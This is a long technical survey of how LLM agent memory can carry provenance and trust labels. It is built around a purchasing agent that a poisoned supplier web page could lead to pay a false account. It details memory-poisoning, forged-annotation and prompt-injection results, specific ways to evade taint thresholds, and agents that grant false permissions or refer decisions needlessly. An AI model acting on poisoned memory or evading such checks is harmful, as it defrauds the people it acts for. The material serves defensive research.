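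Paraphrase can change what a trusted note permits, even without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had models maintain records of who could approve purchases, system changes and trades. In one case, a manager allowed a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrowed the permission to lunches. A later accounting entry listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model added refreshments to the stored permission, and the agent could then order them.

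When models updated structured memory one step at a time, they created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Agents acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials. Checking the source of each permission can catch the caterer case, because the accounting entry had no authority to grant anything, but it can't catch a note that omits a limit or expiry date from a permission the manager really gave. To catch that, the application has to keep the manager's original words and check the note against them.

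## Can the model label its own notes?

Louck's monitor can keep a label on a paraphrased note only if it has a record of which sources the paraphrase used. The model that wrote the note seems the obvious one to supply them. It could end the sentence about account 4417 with "source: Acme's website", so that a model reading the note in a later session could treat it with caution.

### Annotations and metadata

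A label that a model writes in its own note is part of the note's text, so any later model can rewrite it. The alternative is to store the label as metadata, in a separate field that the application fills in from its own records and the model can't edit.

Suppose the agent reads Acme's entry in the company register, then Acme's website, and saves one note: "Acme's registered office is 12 Mill Lane. It now takes payments at account 4417." The application has a list of everything in the context, so it labels the whole note U. The model could be more exact and attribute the first sentence to the register and the second to the website. But the application's metadata records that the website was in the context when the agent wrote the note, while the model's annotation is its own account of where each sentence came from, which may be wrong.

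Annotations can also disappear. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) fed several memory products casual remarks, such as a user mentioning that Alice had been promoted to admin. In all five wordings tried, Mem0 and LangMem both stated as fact that Alice was an admin. Zep, which stores facts as a graph, dropped the attribution for 12 out of 12 people, although it also kept the original message. A note beginning "According to its website, Acme..." could lose that attribution in the same way.

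### How well models name their sources

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of self-report, which used two Llama-2 models that are now very old. It asked the models which documents an answer depended on. Each question came with 14 documents containing invented people's social security numbers and dates of birth, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. The 7-billion-parameter model named exactly the right set of documents for 1 of 63 questions (1.59%), and the 70-billion-parameter model did so for 8 (12.70%).

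Another, easier test used only two labels, trusted and untrusted. In 20 conversations, the answer didn't need the untrusted search result, so the trusted label was correct. The smaller model's self-report gave that label in 45% of these conversations and the larger model's in 80%. But 11% of the larger model's upgrades to trusted were mistakes, because the answer did need the untrusted result.

Research on newer models has mostly studied citations, which raise a slightly different question. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model actually used that source to produce the claim. It argues that nobody can establish faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone. One reason, described in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), is that if a retrieved document also appeared in the training data, the model may recall the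 passage instead of reading it, and the output will be identical.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured correctness in 14 models that wrote research reports from web searches. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nearly always cited working links to pages on the right topic. Yet the cited page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and GPT-5 Mini did worst. (A language model did the judging, after the researchers had checked 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.)

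When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A purchasing agent that reads dozens of pages before writing its notes may have the same problem.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't make annotations safe to use as labels. If 12 Mill Lane appears both in the register and on the website, citing the register counts as correct even if the model took the address from the website.

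### Annotations under attack

A page that influences a note can also influence its annotation, which is a bigger problem than carelessness by the model. Acme's page might state that the company register confirms account 4417, and the model might then write "source: company register". The page could also contain a line in the agent's exact annotation format, which the model may copy into the note.

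Kwon tested how much a forged source helps an attacker. An access-control agent decided requests from Alice, whose real clearance was "viewer", using a memory that listed her as an admin. When the false memory was written as plain fact, five models granted unauthorised access in 81% of requests. Adding a false claim that the memory came from the "system of record" left the rate at 81%. Attributing it to "a user" also made little difference, except with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate fell to 47%.

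Expressing doubt in the wording did reduce unauthorised grants. With "Alice is probably an admin", they fell to zero on both Claude models and to 24–40% on the other three. The 81% depends on the mix of requests in Kwon's test, so the comparison between wordings is more informative than the figure.

Some memory systems are designed to infer trust from how a statement sounds. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) used a model to score each statement's reliability from 0 to 1, lowering the score for phrases such as "I think" and raising it for "confirmed". False statements in an authoritative style scored 0.96 on average, against 0.25 for hedged ones. The result shows that a writer can control the score through wording, but it doesn't show how a deployed product would do, because Singh wrote both the statements and the scorer.

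Singh's repair is to combine the two kinds of trust by taking the lower one:

r = min(p, c)

A statement's reliability is r = min(p, c), where p is the trust the system gives to the channel through which the statement arrived and c is the trust inferred from its content. Wording can therefore reduce the trust that the channel provides but can't add to it. A confident claim from a web page with p = 0.2 gets min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2, and a hedged remark from a user with p = 0.9 gets min(0.9, 0.25) = 0.25.

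In a simulation, an attacker tried to overturn a belief that rested on four trusted statements. When the system based trust on a statement's content, a single confident false statement succeeded every time. With the minimum rule, 50 false statements sent through a channel rated 0.2 never succeeded. The protection held for channels rated up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. It also failed completely when the false statement passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's rating, which is Louck's echo route. Preventing this last failure requires taint tracking, which Singh describes but doesn't implement.

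### A writer may lower a label but never raise it

The same rule works for labels in a lattice, where the join does the job of the minimum. If ℓ_context is the label from the application's records and ℓ_annotation is the label the model proposes, the note gets

ℓ_note = ℓ_context ⊔ ℓ_annotation

The model can lower a note from a trusted context by marking it U, but a note from an untrusted context stays untrusted even if the model marks it T. Karunanidhi describes a released memory system with a similar restriction, in which callers can't give a new entry a higher trust level than their own.

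Letting a writer only lower labels, never raise them, limits the harm from a wrong annotation. If a writer can raise labels, one successful injection can mark account 4417 as trusted, and the payment check then allows the payment. If it can only lower them, the same injection at worst makes a good note untrusted, and the user has to answer an unnecessary question. The rule also doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, because a model that names its sources correctly 99% of the time would still be unsafe to rely on if an attacker could choose the remaining 1%.

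The rule also discards correct information, such as an accurate annotation that the Mill Lane sentence came from the register. Only endorsement by someone other than the writer can then raise the label. Singh's tests show a related problem. When true corrections arrived through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%, because the rule discounted them as heavily as false ones.

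An attacker might also try to exploit the agent's permission to lower labels. If a web page could get the agent to lower the label on the firm's record of Acme's real account, the real and false account numbers would have the same label. The permission should therefore cover only the note the agent is writing.

### What annotations are good for

Letting the model lower a note's trust is useful when the context is clean but the information is doubtful. Suppose the user says, "I think Acme's invoices are due on the 15th, but I'd have to check." The context has label T, so the application would store the date as trusted. The application's records don't capture the user's hesitation, but the model can recognize it and mark the note as unconfirmed.

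Kwon found that the word "reportedly" or an "unverified" tag next to a confident sentence often had no effect on models. Putting the doubt into the sentence itself worked better, as in "The user thinks invoices are due on the 15th but hasn't checked". When Kwon instructed the extracting model to preserve hedges this way, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and statements that users had made confidently remained usable. This helps with honest uncertainty, but an attacker can write without hedging.

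Annotations also help people check a note. A user deciding whether to approve account 4417 can open the cited page much faster than they could search the agent's whole history. Given Onweller and colleagues' results, the user should still read the page rather than take the citation as confirmation. The application can catch some errors itself by comparing each citation with its list of pages the agent opened.

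A third use of the model's self-report is to narrow the search for what influenced a sentence. If the model attributes a sentence to the register, the application can test that claim first by generating the sentence again without the website. The label then comes from the second run, not from the self-report.

### Do models heed a label they can see?

So far the application has not shown its metadata to the model. It could show the label, for example by putting "untrusted, from a web page" in front of the supplier note when a later session loads it. The payment check would work the same way, but the model might reason more carefully.

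Research on the internals of models suggests that they infer where text came from using both such markers and the text inside them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of four open models to detect whether a model was processing text as the user's words or as tool output. When they placed text that sounded like a user inside the markers for tool output, the classifiers still labeled it mainly as the user's. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

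Kwon tested how labels affect decisions by giving an access-control agent a wrong clearance for Alice, either as a plain fact, with a note that it was unverified, or with an instruction not to trust it and to pass the decision to a human. In a separate test the clearance was correct, so the agent should have decided for itself.

| Model | Wrong grants: plain fact | Wrong grants: "unverified" | Wrong grants: "do not trust" | Needless referrals: "unverified" | Needless referrals: "do not trust" |
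|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The mild label helped with the Claude models and had little or no effect on the others. The firm instruction stopped every wrong grant, but only because the agent stopped deciding anything. In a further test on three of the models, Kwon gave the agent a reliable staff directory to compare with the memory, and the agent decided every case correctly. That result depends on the directory being right, and the scenarios were few and artificial.

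Labels have some effect even on very small models. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters an outdated note alongside the current, authoritative value. Removing the heading that identified the text as notes made the models follow the outdated value 23 to 39 percentage points more often. A false date that made the note look newer raised that rate by more than 50 points in the two larger models and by 26 and 15 points in the two smaller ones. The larger models were easier to mislead because they could read the dates correctly. An application that shows labels to a model therefore has to write them itself and strip any imitations from the text. Resolving the conflict before the model saw the text brought accuracy close to 100% at every model size.

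Numerical scores seem no easier for models to use. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, plus a hint from a predictor with a stated accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability a and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by

a ÷ ((1 − a)/3) = 3a/(1 − a)

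At a = 25% this equals 1, so the hint should change nothing. At 0% it equals 0, so the model should rule out the suggested answer. Both models moved towards the suggested answer in both cases. A note labelled "reliability 0.2" may therefore sway the agent far more than the number warrants.

A small pilot in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives the most direct comparison between labelling untrusted text and removing it. One model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly from labelled sources, but 32 when the researchers added five contradictory summaries, also labelled. When software filtered out the summaries first, the score was necessarily 45 again, because the model received its original input. The model was unreliable even without the summaries, and in 19 of 32 cases its judgment changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

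*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes sources visible to the model and enforces trust outside it. Ordinary code ranks the inputs by source, and a fixed monitor chooses any outside action from trusted inputs alone. A less trusted source can contribute to an answer but can't override a more trusted one. With Gemma 4 26B, the share of answers that included a less trusted source's fact with attribution, rather than omitting it, rose from 0% to 92%. Shkolnikov proves the limit on actions but can only measure how well the answers resist injection.

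For the purchasing agent, a visible label matters most when the user asks, "What's Acme's account number?" The payment check doesn't cover replies, so the user learns that the number came from a web page only if the model includes that in its answer or the application displays it.

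## How are labels stored and combined in long-term memory?

For the payment check to work weeks later, the memory store has to return the supplier note with its label, and the label has to be right even after other software has merged, shortened or rewritten the note. A single "untrusted" flag beside the text is enough to block a payment, but it doesn't record why the note is untrusted or determine what label to give a summary of that note and ten others.

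### What to record with each note

A useful record for the supplier note would hold the following:

| Field | Value for the supplier note | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The purchasing agent | Finds everything a faulty agent wrote |
| Origin | Acme's website, with its address and a copy or fingerprint of the page | Sets the label and finds other notes from the same site |
| Parents | The page and every other item in the context | Passes the label on and traces what came from what |
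| Time | When the agent read the page and saved the note | Separates notes from before and after a break-in |
| Label | U | Decides what the agent may do with the note |
| Tamper check | A signature over the text and all the other fields | Reveals later edits |

A memory needs separate fields for its writer and its origin, because a firm's own agent can write a note whose content came from a stranger's website. *SuperLocalMemory* records the writer's identity and trust score, the protocol through which each memory arrived, and a list of later changes, but not the web page the content came from.

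Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few report using records that reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests a complete chain of provenance.

### Merging, deduplicating and summarising

Suppose the user dictates "Acme's invoices are due on the 15th" and the agent also saves the supplier note. A store may merge the two into "Acme: invoices due on the 15th, account 4417". The join labels the merged entry U, which taints the due date even though it came from the user. If the store keeps the older entry's label instead, the account number from the note becomes trusted. Merging only entries with the same label, or labeling each field separately, avoids both errors.

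Duplicates need a different rule, because the join is meant for text that depends on both inputs. If the Mill Lane address reaches the store from both the company register and Acme's website, the register entry supports the address on its own. The store can keep the trusted entry and list the website as a second source. If it used the join, anyone could make a trusted note untrusted by repeating it on a web page.

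This works only for exact copies. Suppose the user's contract gives Acme's account as 2085 and an untrusted source gives it as 4417. A store that compares texts by meaning might treat "Acme's account is 2085" and "Acme's account is 4417" as duplicates, or the second as an update of the first. Keeping the new number with the old label would make an untrusted number look trusted, and overwriting the old entry would lose the only trusted number. The store should therefore keep both entries and never let an untrusted one replace a trusted one.

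Repeated summarising makes over-tainting worse, because a single untrusted note taints the whole summary. Summarising trusted and untrusted notes separately prevents this. If the store deletes the notes it has summarised, the summary can no longer be traced to the website its content came from. The store can instead delete each note's text but keep its identifier, origin and label.

Retrieval combines notes too. A session that loads ten memories takes the join of their labels, unless the application hides the untrusted ones in variables. Untrusted entries also compete with trusted ones for places in the search results. When Karunanidhi added three false memories for each question, they made up 20% of the 15 memories returned, and a false one always ranked first. Removing them after the search would not bring back the genuine memories they had displaced. This displacement is an implicit flow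 that the labels on the remaining memories don't record. Searching trusted and untrusted entries separately would prevent it.

### The MemLineage record

*MemLineage* presents a memory system that attaches a record like the one above to every entry. Besides the text, writer, time and parents, the record includes a hash of the source data and a hash of the prompt at the time of writing. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The record also has one of four trust levels, where a higher number means less trust:

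- **0, Trusted:** the user's prompts and entries that the user explicitly authorised
- **1, Derived-Trusted:** text that a model wrote from acceptable parents
- **2, Derived-Untrusted:** text that a model wrote from untrusted parents
- **3, External:** web pages, third-party documents and messages from agents outside the system's control

The system signs each record with the writer's private key, and the signature covers every other field. If someone edits the database to change a level from 3 to 0, the signature no longer matches and the system drops the record at the next retrieval. But a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the label was correct when the record was signed. In a test version that used signatures but did not record derivations, the agent's own summary of an outside document passed as trusted because the summary had a valid signature.

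The records also go into an append-only log, like the ones browsers and certificate authorities use to make website certificates public. Each new entry changes a single hash at the top of the log, so anyone who holds an earlier hash can detect whether the history was rewritten. To delete an entry, the system adds a tombstone, a marker that identifies the entry and gives the reason for deletion, and leaves the original log record in place. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries takes about 0.7 milliseconds, both far less than a model call.

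### Passing taint along strong edges

Every entry is a node in a graph, with an edge from each parent p to each entry c derived from it. The edge has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the parent influenced the new text. The system sets the new entry's level with this rule:

trust(c) = max over parents p of [w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

The bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Higher numbers mean less trust, so taking the maximum is a join that ignores edges whose weight is at or below τ. Suppose the supplier note has two parents, Acme's page (level 3, weight 0.9) and a register entry (level 0). With τ = 0.3, the note's level is max(3, 0) = 3.

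By the definitions, a summary of a web page should have level 2, but the formula can only copy a level from a parent or return 0. This mismatch doesn't affect the final check, which treats levels 2 and 3 as untrusted.

*MemLineage* proves that an entry stays untrusted if every edge on some path from an untrusted ancestor has a weight above the threshold. Whether the weights are above it depends on how they are assigned. The simplest method gives weight 1 to everything the agent retrieved, which amounts to joining all the retrieved labels. Another uses a second model to score each parent.

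If no parent exceeds the threshold, the entry becomes Trusted. The paper calls this conservative because the rule doesn't attribute untrusted ancestors to an entry without evidence. For a payment check, however, the rule is permissive, because an attacker who can get every weight scored low gets a trusted entry. A deployment can reverse the default, but it will then get more false alarms.

A missing parent has the same effect. The published software treats the agent's latest list of retrieved items as the possible parents of its next note. If it works as described, an agent could retrieve Acme's page, then run another search that removes the page from that list before the agent saves its note.

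### The gate on sensitive actions

When a session retrieves a memory, the software wraps the text in tags that show the memory's trust level. Before a sensitive tool call, a gate outside the model finds the tagged memories that the call's arguments refer to. For each important argument, a policy lists the sources that may supply it. For example, the policy might allow a payee from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside to-do list.

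The gate can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. It can also remove the untrusted text and have the agent try again, or replace the untrusted argument with a value from a trusted source. With the supplier note and the contract both in memory, the replacement would send Acme's payment to 2085 instead of 4417. That is right if someone has tampered with the website. If Acme has changed banks, the money would go to its old account, so a firm might prefer to have the gate ask the user.

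### How a threshold loses the taint

The researchers tested the rule on chains in which the agent summarises a page, then summarises the summary, and so on. They assumed that a judge model becomes less confident at each step and gives the K-th edge the weight

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The weights fall along the chain, so the last edge decides whether the taint survives. It does only if τ is below w_K.

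| Number of derivations, K | Weight of the last edge | Highest tested threshold that kept the taint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

With τ = 0.3, the fourth edge still passes at 0.309, but the fifth fails at 0.216. The fifth summary then becomes Trusted, and so does everything the agent later derives from it alone, however high the later weights are.

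*MemLineage* recommends a threshold of at most 0.10 for five derivations, where it says a one-step test "would suggest" 0.30. Any threshold below 0.216 would work for five derivations, but the paper's tests included no values between 0.10 and 0.30. The 0.30 is the largest tested threshold that works for three steps. For one step, 0.50 worked in the paper's own results, and anything below 0.9 would have. One-step tests can still suggest too high a threshold, because 0.50 would lose the taint at the third derivation.

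Lowering the threshold only delays the loss of taint. At a threshold of 0.10, the taint disappears at the eighth derivation, where the weight is 0.074. An agent that writes each monthly summary from the previous one would lose the taint in eight months. If weights keep shrinking, only τ = 0 preserves taint through chains of any length, and then every parent with nonzero weight passes on its taint.

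The shrinking weights are an assumption, since a script supplied them in place of a judge model. A real judge might give 0.9 to every faithful summary, and then any threshold below 0.9 would keep the taint indefinitely. But an attacker could avoid the threshold without a long chain by spreading the influence across several pages. The rule takes the largest single contribution rather than the sum, so four planted pages with weights of 0.25 each would fall below a threshold of 0.3.

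### What the tests cover

The main results come from a scripted test without a language model, in which each combination of attack and defence has one fixed outcome. The undefended system failed against all three attacks, signatures alone stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. These runs gave every edge a weight of 1, so they didn't test the threshold. In separate checks, three evasions got past the default settings: omitting the untrusted parent, lowering its weight to 0.20 with the threshold at 0.3, and using a chain of five summaries. Stricter settings blocked all three. One of them blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents, which also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had stored directly.

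The researchers also tested live models on a two-session task, in which an agent summarises an outside document and later acts on the summary. GPT-5.3-Codex made the unsafe call in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with the full system, though the 95% interval for the rate with the full system extends to 16%.

The AgentDojo test used only six banking cases, from three user tasks and two injection tasks. With ordinary settings, one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence and none with the gate. The researchers then made the agent deliberately vulnerable by having it treat records in tool results as trusted instructions:

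| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Signatures only | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Gate refuses the call | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Gate removes untrusted text and retries | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Gate replaces the bad argument | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Zero successes in six cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, using the same type of interval as the two-session test. AgentDojo also has no memory between sessions, so these cases test the gate but not the stored labels. The trusted bill details came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real firm would need to get them from its bank or accounting software.

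A scripted comparison gives some support for checking an action's arguments one by one. It covered 13 actions where trusted values and untrusted text appeared together. When the system blocked every action with untrusted text in its context, no legitimate action was completed. When it checked each argument instead, nine were completed, and it still blocked every value from the attacker.

### Checking a plan against stored labels

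*SPA* has no threshold to set, because it always combines the labels of everything that a result depends on. Each label is a pair (c, i), where c is the confidentiality level and i the integrity level. Trusted data has the higher integrity level, as in Biba's scheme, so the combined label is

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

The symbol ⊓ means the greatest lower bound, which is the less trusted of two levels. A text derived from the firm's payroll file (secret, trusted) and Acme's website (public, untrusted) is therefore secret and untrusted.

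When a request finishes, the system stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description that the planner may read. The planner wrote the description itself before seeing any outside data, so it contains no text from an attacker. *SPA* uses a case much like the supplier note, in which the user asks on Monday for an Acme invoice and on Tuesday asks the agent to pay it:

1. The planner sees that Monday's request produced invoice details, but doesn't see the account number.
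2. It writes a complete plan to retrieve the invoice, extract the account and pay.
3. Before any tool runs, a checker goes through the plan, including both branches of every condition, and restores the invoice's stored label at the retrieval step.
4. The payment tool requires trusted inputs, so the checker rejects the plan and the request ends.

SPA does not let the planner revise a rejected plan, to prevent an unsafe plan from changing step by step until it passes. CaMeLoT, by contrast, sends rejected plans back for rewriting.

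The researchers tested this over several requests by splitting AgentDojo's 97 user tasks into conversations of two to five turns, with GPT-5.4 nano as the planner. With label checks on, the planner retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the turns where one existed, so hiding the values did not prevent reuse. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with the checks and 0.3% without, so fixing the plan in advance provided most of the protection. The attacks were also a poor test of memory, since most tried to inject instructions rather than false values that a later request would use. The checks reduced completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate tasks pass outside data to sensitive tools.

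### Scores and rankings

Many memory systems rate entries on a scale and don't set rules for their use. In SuperLocalMemory, every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0 and loses the right to write or delete once its score falls below 0.3. A contradictory entry has a signal of −0.02, which the system shrinks as the agent's history grows:

new score = old score + signal ÷ (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of signals so far. Take an agent with 100 harmless operations and a score of 1.0 that begins writing contradictory entries. If each entry triggers only that one signal, the agent can write about 84 of them before the system blocks it. Those entries keep the higher scores that the agent had when it wrote them. (The published tests use a different formula with a starting score of 0.667, but the drop there is also gradual.)

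Karunanidhi's study from August 2026 shows what happens when trust is one part of a search ranking. The product he tested adds up several terms, of which two matter here:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the query. Ordinary conversation has a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted content has 0, so an untrusted memory overtakes an otherwise equal trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than

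0.7 × w_t ÷ w_s

| Trust weight w_t | Similarity weight w_s | Lead that an untrusted memory needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (as shipped) | 0.60 | 0.175 |
| 0.35 (raised) | 0.45 | 0.544 |

The false memories reused words from the questions, which gave them a similarity lead of about 0.32. That lead was large enough to overcome the shipped setting, so the setting made no detectable difference. At the raised setting, an untrusted memory can't outrank any trusted memory with a similarity above about 0.46, because similarity can't exceed 1. In a store of 250 entries on related topics, enough trusted memories usually exceed that level to fill the results, so the search found none of the answers when they had arrived through untrusted channels.

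An attacker could use this to make a fact disappear by getting genuine content into the store through a channel the system distrusts. Even so, the raised setting didn't hide all the false memories. In the original test, they still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text, and accuracy recovered only from 30% to 47.5%.

A ranking controls only whether the model sees a memory. If the supplier note is the best match for "Acme's account", or the store holds too few trusted entries to fill the results, the agent gets the note and may pay 4417. A label lets the agent read the note but still blocks the payment. Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of search results that untrusted entries can fill, but hasn't tested this. The limit would preserve some access to untrusted facts, but the payment would still need its own check.

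A combined score can also let usefulness make up for a doubtful origin. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built a memory manager for small devices such as robots that rates each entry by

(value − λ × harm) ÷ size in bytes

Harm includes the risk from the entry's origin, and λ sets how much harm counts. The device uses one score to choose which memories to keep, send to other devices or accept from them. In tests, this cut peak memory from 286.7 to 107.4 kilobytes and the success rate of injections from 75% to zero. Without the origin term, the success rate of injections remained high.

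But the origin term also depends on whether an entry resembles an instruction, and the supplier note doesn't resemble one. The term distinguishes outside content from text that the agent derived itself, so the agent's summary of Acme's page could count as the agent's own text. Deleting entries to save space can also remove the page that a surviving note came from, unless the system keeps a record of that page.

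### Cleaning up after a bad source

Suppose Acme tells the firm that someone controlled its website from 3 to 9 May. The supplier note was already labelled untrusted, but a user may have endorsed it since then, and other notes may include the account number. A hacked supplier registry would be worse, because everything taken from it is labelled T.

With complete records, the firm could repair the store as follows:

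1. Find every entry that came from the bad source during those days. This requires the site's address and the time, because a hash finds only exact copies of a page the firm already has.
2. Follow the parent links forwards to every entry derived from these, and to entries derived from those in turn.
3. Mark all of them untrusted, and suspend any endorsement that relied on them.
4. Rebuild the summaries from their remaining parents. If one of 40 notes in a monthly summary was bad, the other 39 are still usable.
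5. Check the tool calls that used any affected entry.

Step 2 should follow weak edges as well as strong ones. *MemLineage* stores a weight for every recorded parent, including those below the threshold, so a search can still find the fifth summary in the chain after its label has become Trusted. A search can't find a parent that the system never recorded, so the firm could also review everything the agent wrote between opening the bad page and the end of the session.

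Relabelling conflicts with tamper protection because changing a signed label breaks the signature. The store can instead add a tombstone for the old entry and a new signed entry with the corrected label. The log then records both labels and when the correction happened. If endorsing an entry creates a separate trusted copy, as in PerMIT, the copy needs a link to the untrusted original, or the search will miss the copy.

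Simpler records allow a cruder repair. SuperLocalMemory can isolate everything that one agent wrote, which is useful when that agent is hostile. But if the purchasing agent had only read one hacked page, this would isolate all its good notes too, and would miss a summary that another agent wrote from the bad note. Karunanidhi restored his test store exactly because he had recorded the identifier of every false memory as he added it. A firm rarely has such a list, and its agents will have written new notes by the time it starts the repair.

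Relabelling the supplier note can't reverse a payment that relied on it, or correct a copy in another firm's system. The application can make such payments and copies easier to find by recording which memories each tool call used. The firm could then list the payments and ask the bank to recall them.

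## Can a system tell whether untrusted text shaped a note?

A store that records every item in the context as a parent of each note keeps the Mill Lane address untrusted, because Acme's website was in the context when the agent copied the address from the company register. If the website made no difference to the note, the application could drop the U label without letting anything untrusted through. Researchers have built several tests for whether a text influenced a note, and a wrong result does far more harm in some designs than in others.

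### Removing the text and trying again

The obvious test is whether the agent would have written the same note without the untrusted text. The application can delete that text from the context, run the model again and compare the two notes. This test has two complications.

Random sampling makes it harder to detect the influence of untrusted text by running an agent with and without that text and comparing the notes. Models usually pick each piece of text at random from the likely candidates, so two runs on the same context can give different notes. If the agent writes "Acme's registered office is 12 Mill Lane" with the website in its context and "Acme is registered at 12 Mill Lane" without it, the difference may be due to chance. Matching notes are also weak evidence that the website had no influence. If an injected instruction works one time in five, a single pair of runs will usually show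 no effect.

Sources can also stand in for each other. Suppose Acme's website and a trade directory, both untrusted, list account 4417. Deleting either one leaves the note unchanged because the other still has the number, so a test that removes one source at a time would miss the influence of both. Testing every combination takes a lot of compute, because a context with n items has 2ⁿ of them.

### Testing labels instead of documents

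Siddiqui and colleagues avoid most of these combinations. The application only needs to know whether a more permissive label is possible, so it can remove all the documents above that label at once. The website and the directory are both untrusted, so they are removed together, which reveals their joint influence.

Let x be the prompt, C the set of documents in the context, y the note the model wrote, and L the join of the documents' labels. For a label L′ that is at least as permissive (L′ ⊑ L), the reduced context keeps only the documents that L′ allows:

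C[L′] = {c in C : label(c) ⊑ L′}

With two labels, C[T] is simply the trusted documents. The method then measures how well the reduced context predicts the original note, using perplexity. If the model gives the n pieces of the note the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

PP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every piece, and higher values mean more surprise. The label L′ is λ-similar to L if

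PP(y given x and C[L′]) − PP(y given x and C) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. (The general definition allows other measures of quality, but the experiments use this one.) Scoring the existing note this way avoids comparing two random samples.

Suppose the note about account 4417 has 12 pieces, each with a probability of 0.95 when the website is in the context. Its perplexity is 1.05. Without the website, the account number is hard to predict, so suppose the probability of the piece "4417" falls to one in 10,000 while the others stay the same. The perplexity rises to 2.26. The difference of 1.21 is well above 0.2, the tolerance in one of the experiments, so the note stays untrusted. For the Mill Lane note, the register entry remains in the context, so the perplexity hardly changes and the note gets the trusted label.

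Perplexity averages over the whole note, so the test can miss a short part of a long note that depends on untrusted text. If the same account number appears in a 100-piece summary, the same assumptions give perplexities of 1.05 and 1.15. The difference is 0.10, so the test classifies the website as not needed.

### The search

With more than two labels, the algorithm starts at L and tries the labels just below it. It continues downwards from any label that is λ-similar and skips everything below any label that fails. If no label below L passes, it keeps L.

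The result may be several labels, none of which ranks above another in the lattice. In one synthetic example, a question about two people can be answered either from documents A, B and C or from documents A and D. The search should return both sets, and the application chooses between them.

Abandoning a branch after one failure is justified only if adding documents never makes the note less likely. This assumption doesn't always hold because irrelevant documents can distract models, so the search may miss a more permissive label. The note is then more restricted than necessary, but not unsafe.

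### Relabelling or regenerating

After the search, the application could keep the original note and change its label to T. This would be dangerous because the website was in the context when the model wrote the note, so if the test made a mistake, text that an attacker shaped would become trusted. Labels based on the model's own account of its sources have the same weakness, as do MemLineage's edge weights when a judge scores them too low.

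Siddiqui and colleagues instead discard the original note:

1. The model runs on the full context and writes y.
2. The search finds the λ-similar labels.
3. The application picks one of them, L′, and runs the model again on the documents in C[L′].
4. It returns the new note, y′, with the label L′.

The model writes the new note y′ without the website in its context, so the ordinary join rule labels the note T. An attacker who fools the influence test can't insert text into the note, because the test only determines whether a rerun is worth trying.

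Regeneration also handles the implicit flow that a copy check misses, where the website leads the agent to copy the wrong Acme's address from the register. In the rerun, the model chooses between the entries without seeing the website. This works only if earlier steps are labeled correctly. If the agent looked up the wrong company after reading the website, the register's reply must carry the label U, as it does in FIDES, so that the rerun leaves it out.

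A mistaken test result still reduces accuracy. If the test wrongly shows that the website didn't affect the note on account 4417, the rerun has no source for the number. The model may leave the number out or make one up, and a made-up number would get the label T.

### Results on Llama 2

The experiments used the same two Llama 2 models as the self-report tests, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they are early evidence about the method. Of the three datasets, the self-report tests also used the first and the last:

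- **Personal records:** 64 questions with 14 documents each, every document with its own label.
- **News:** 3,465 questions about 240 pairs of articles, one reliable and one unreliable. "Perfect retrieval" means that the context always held the relevant articles, whereas a realistic search sometimes missed them.
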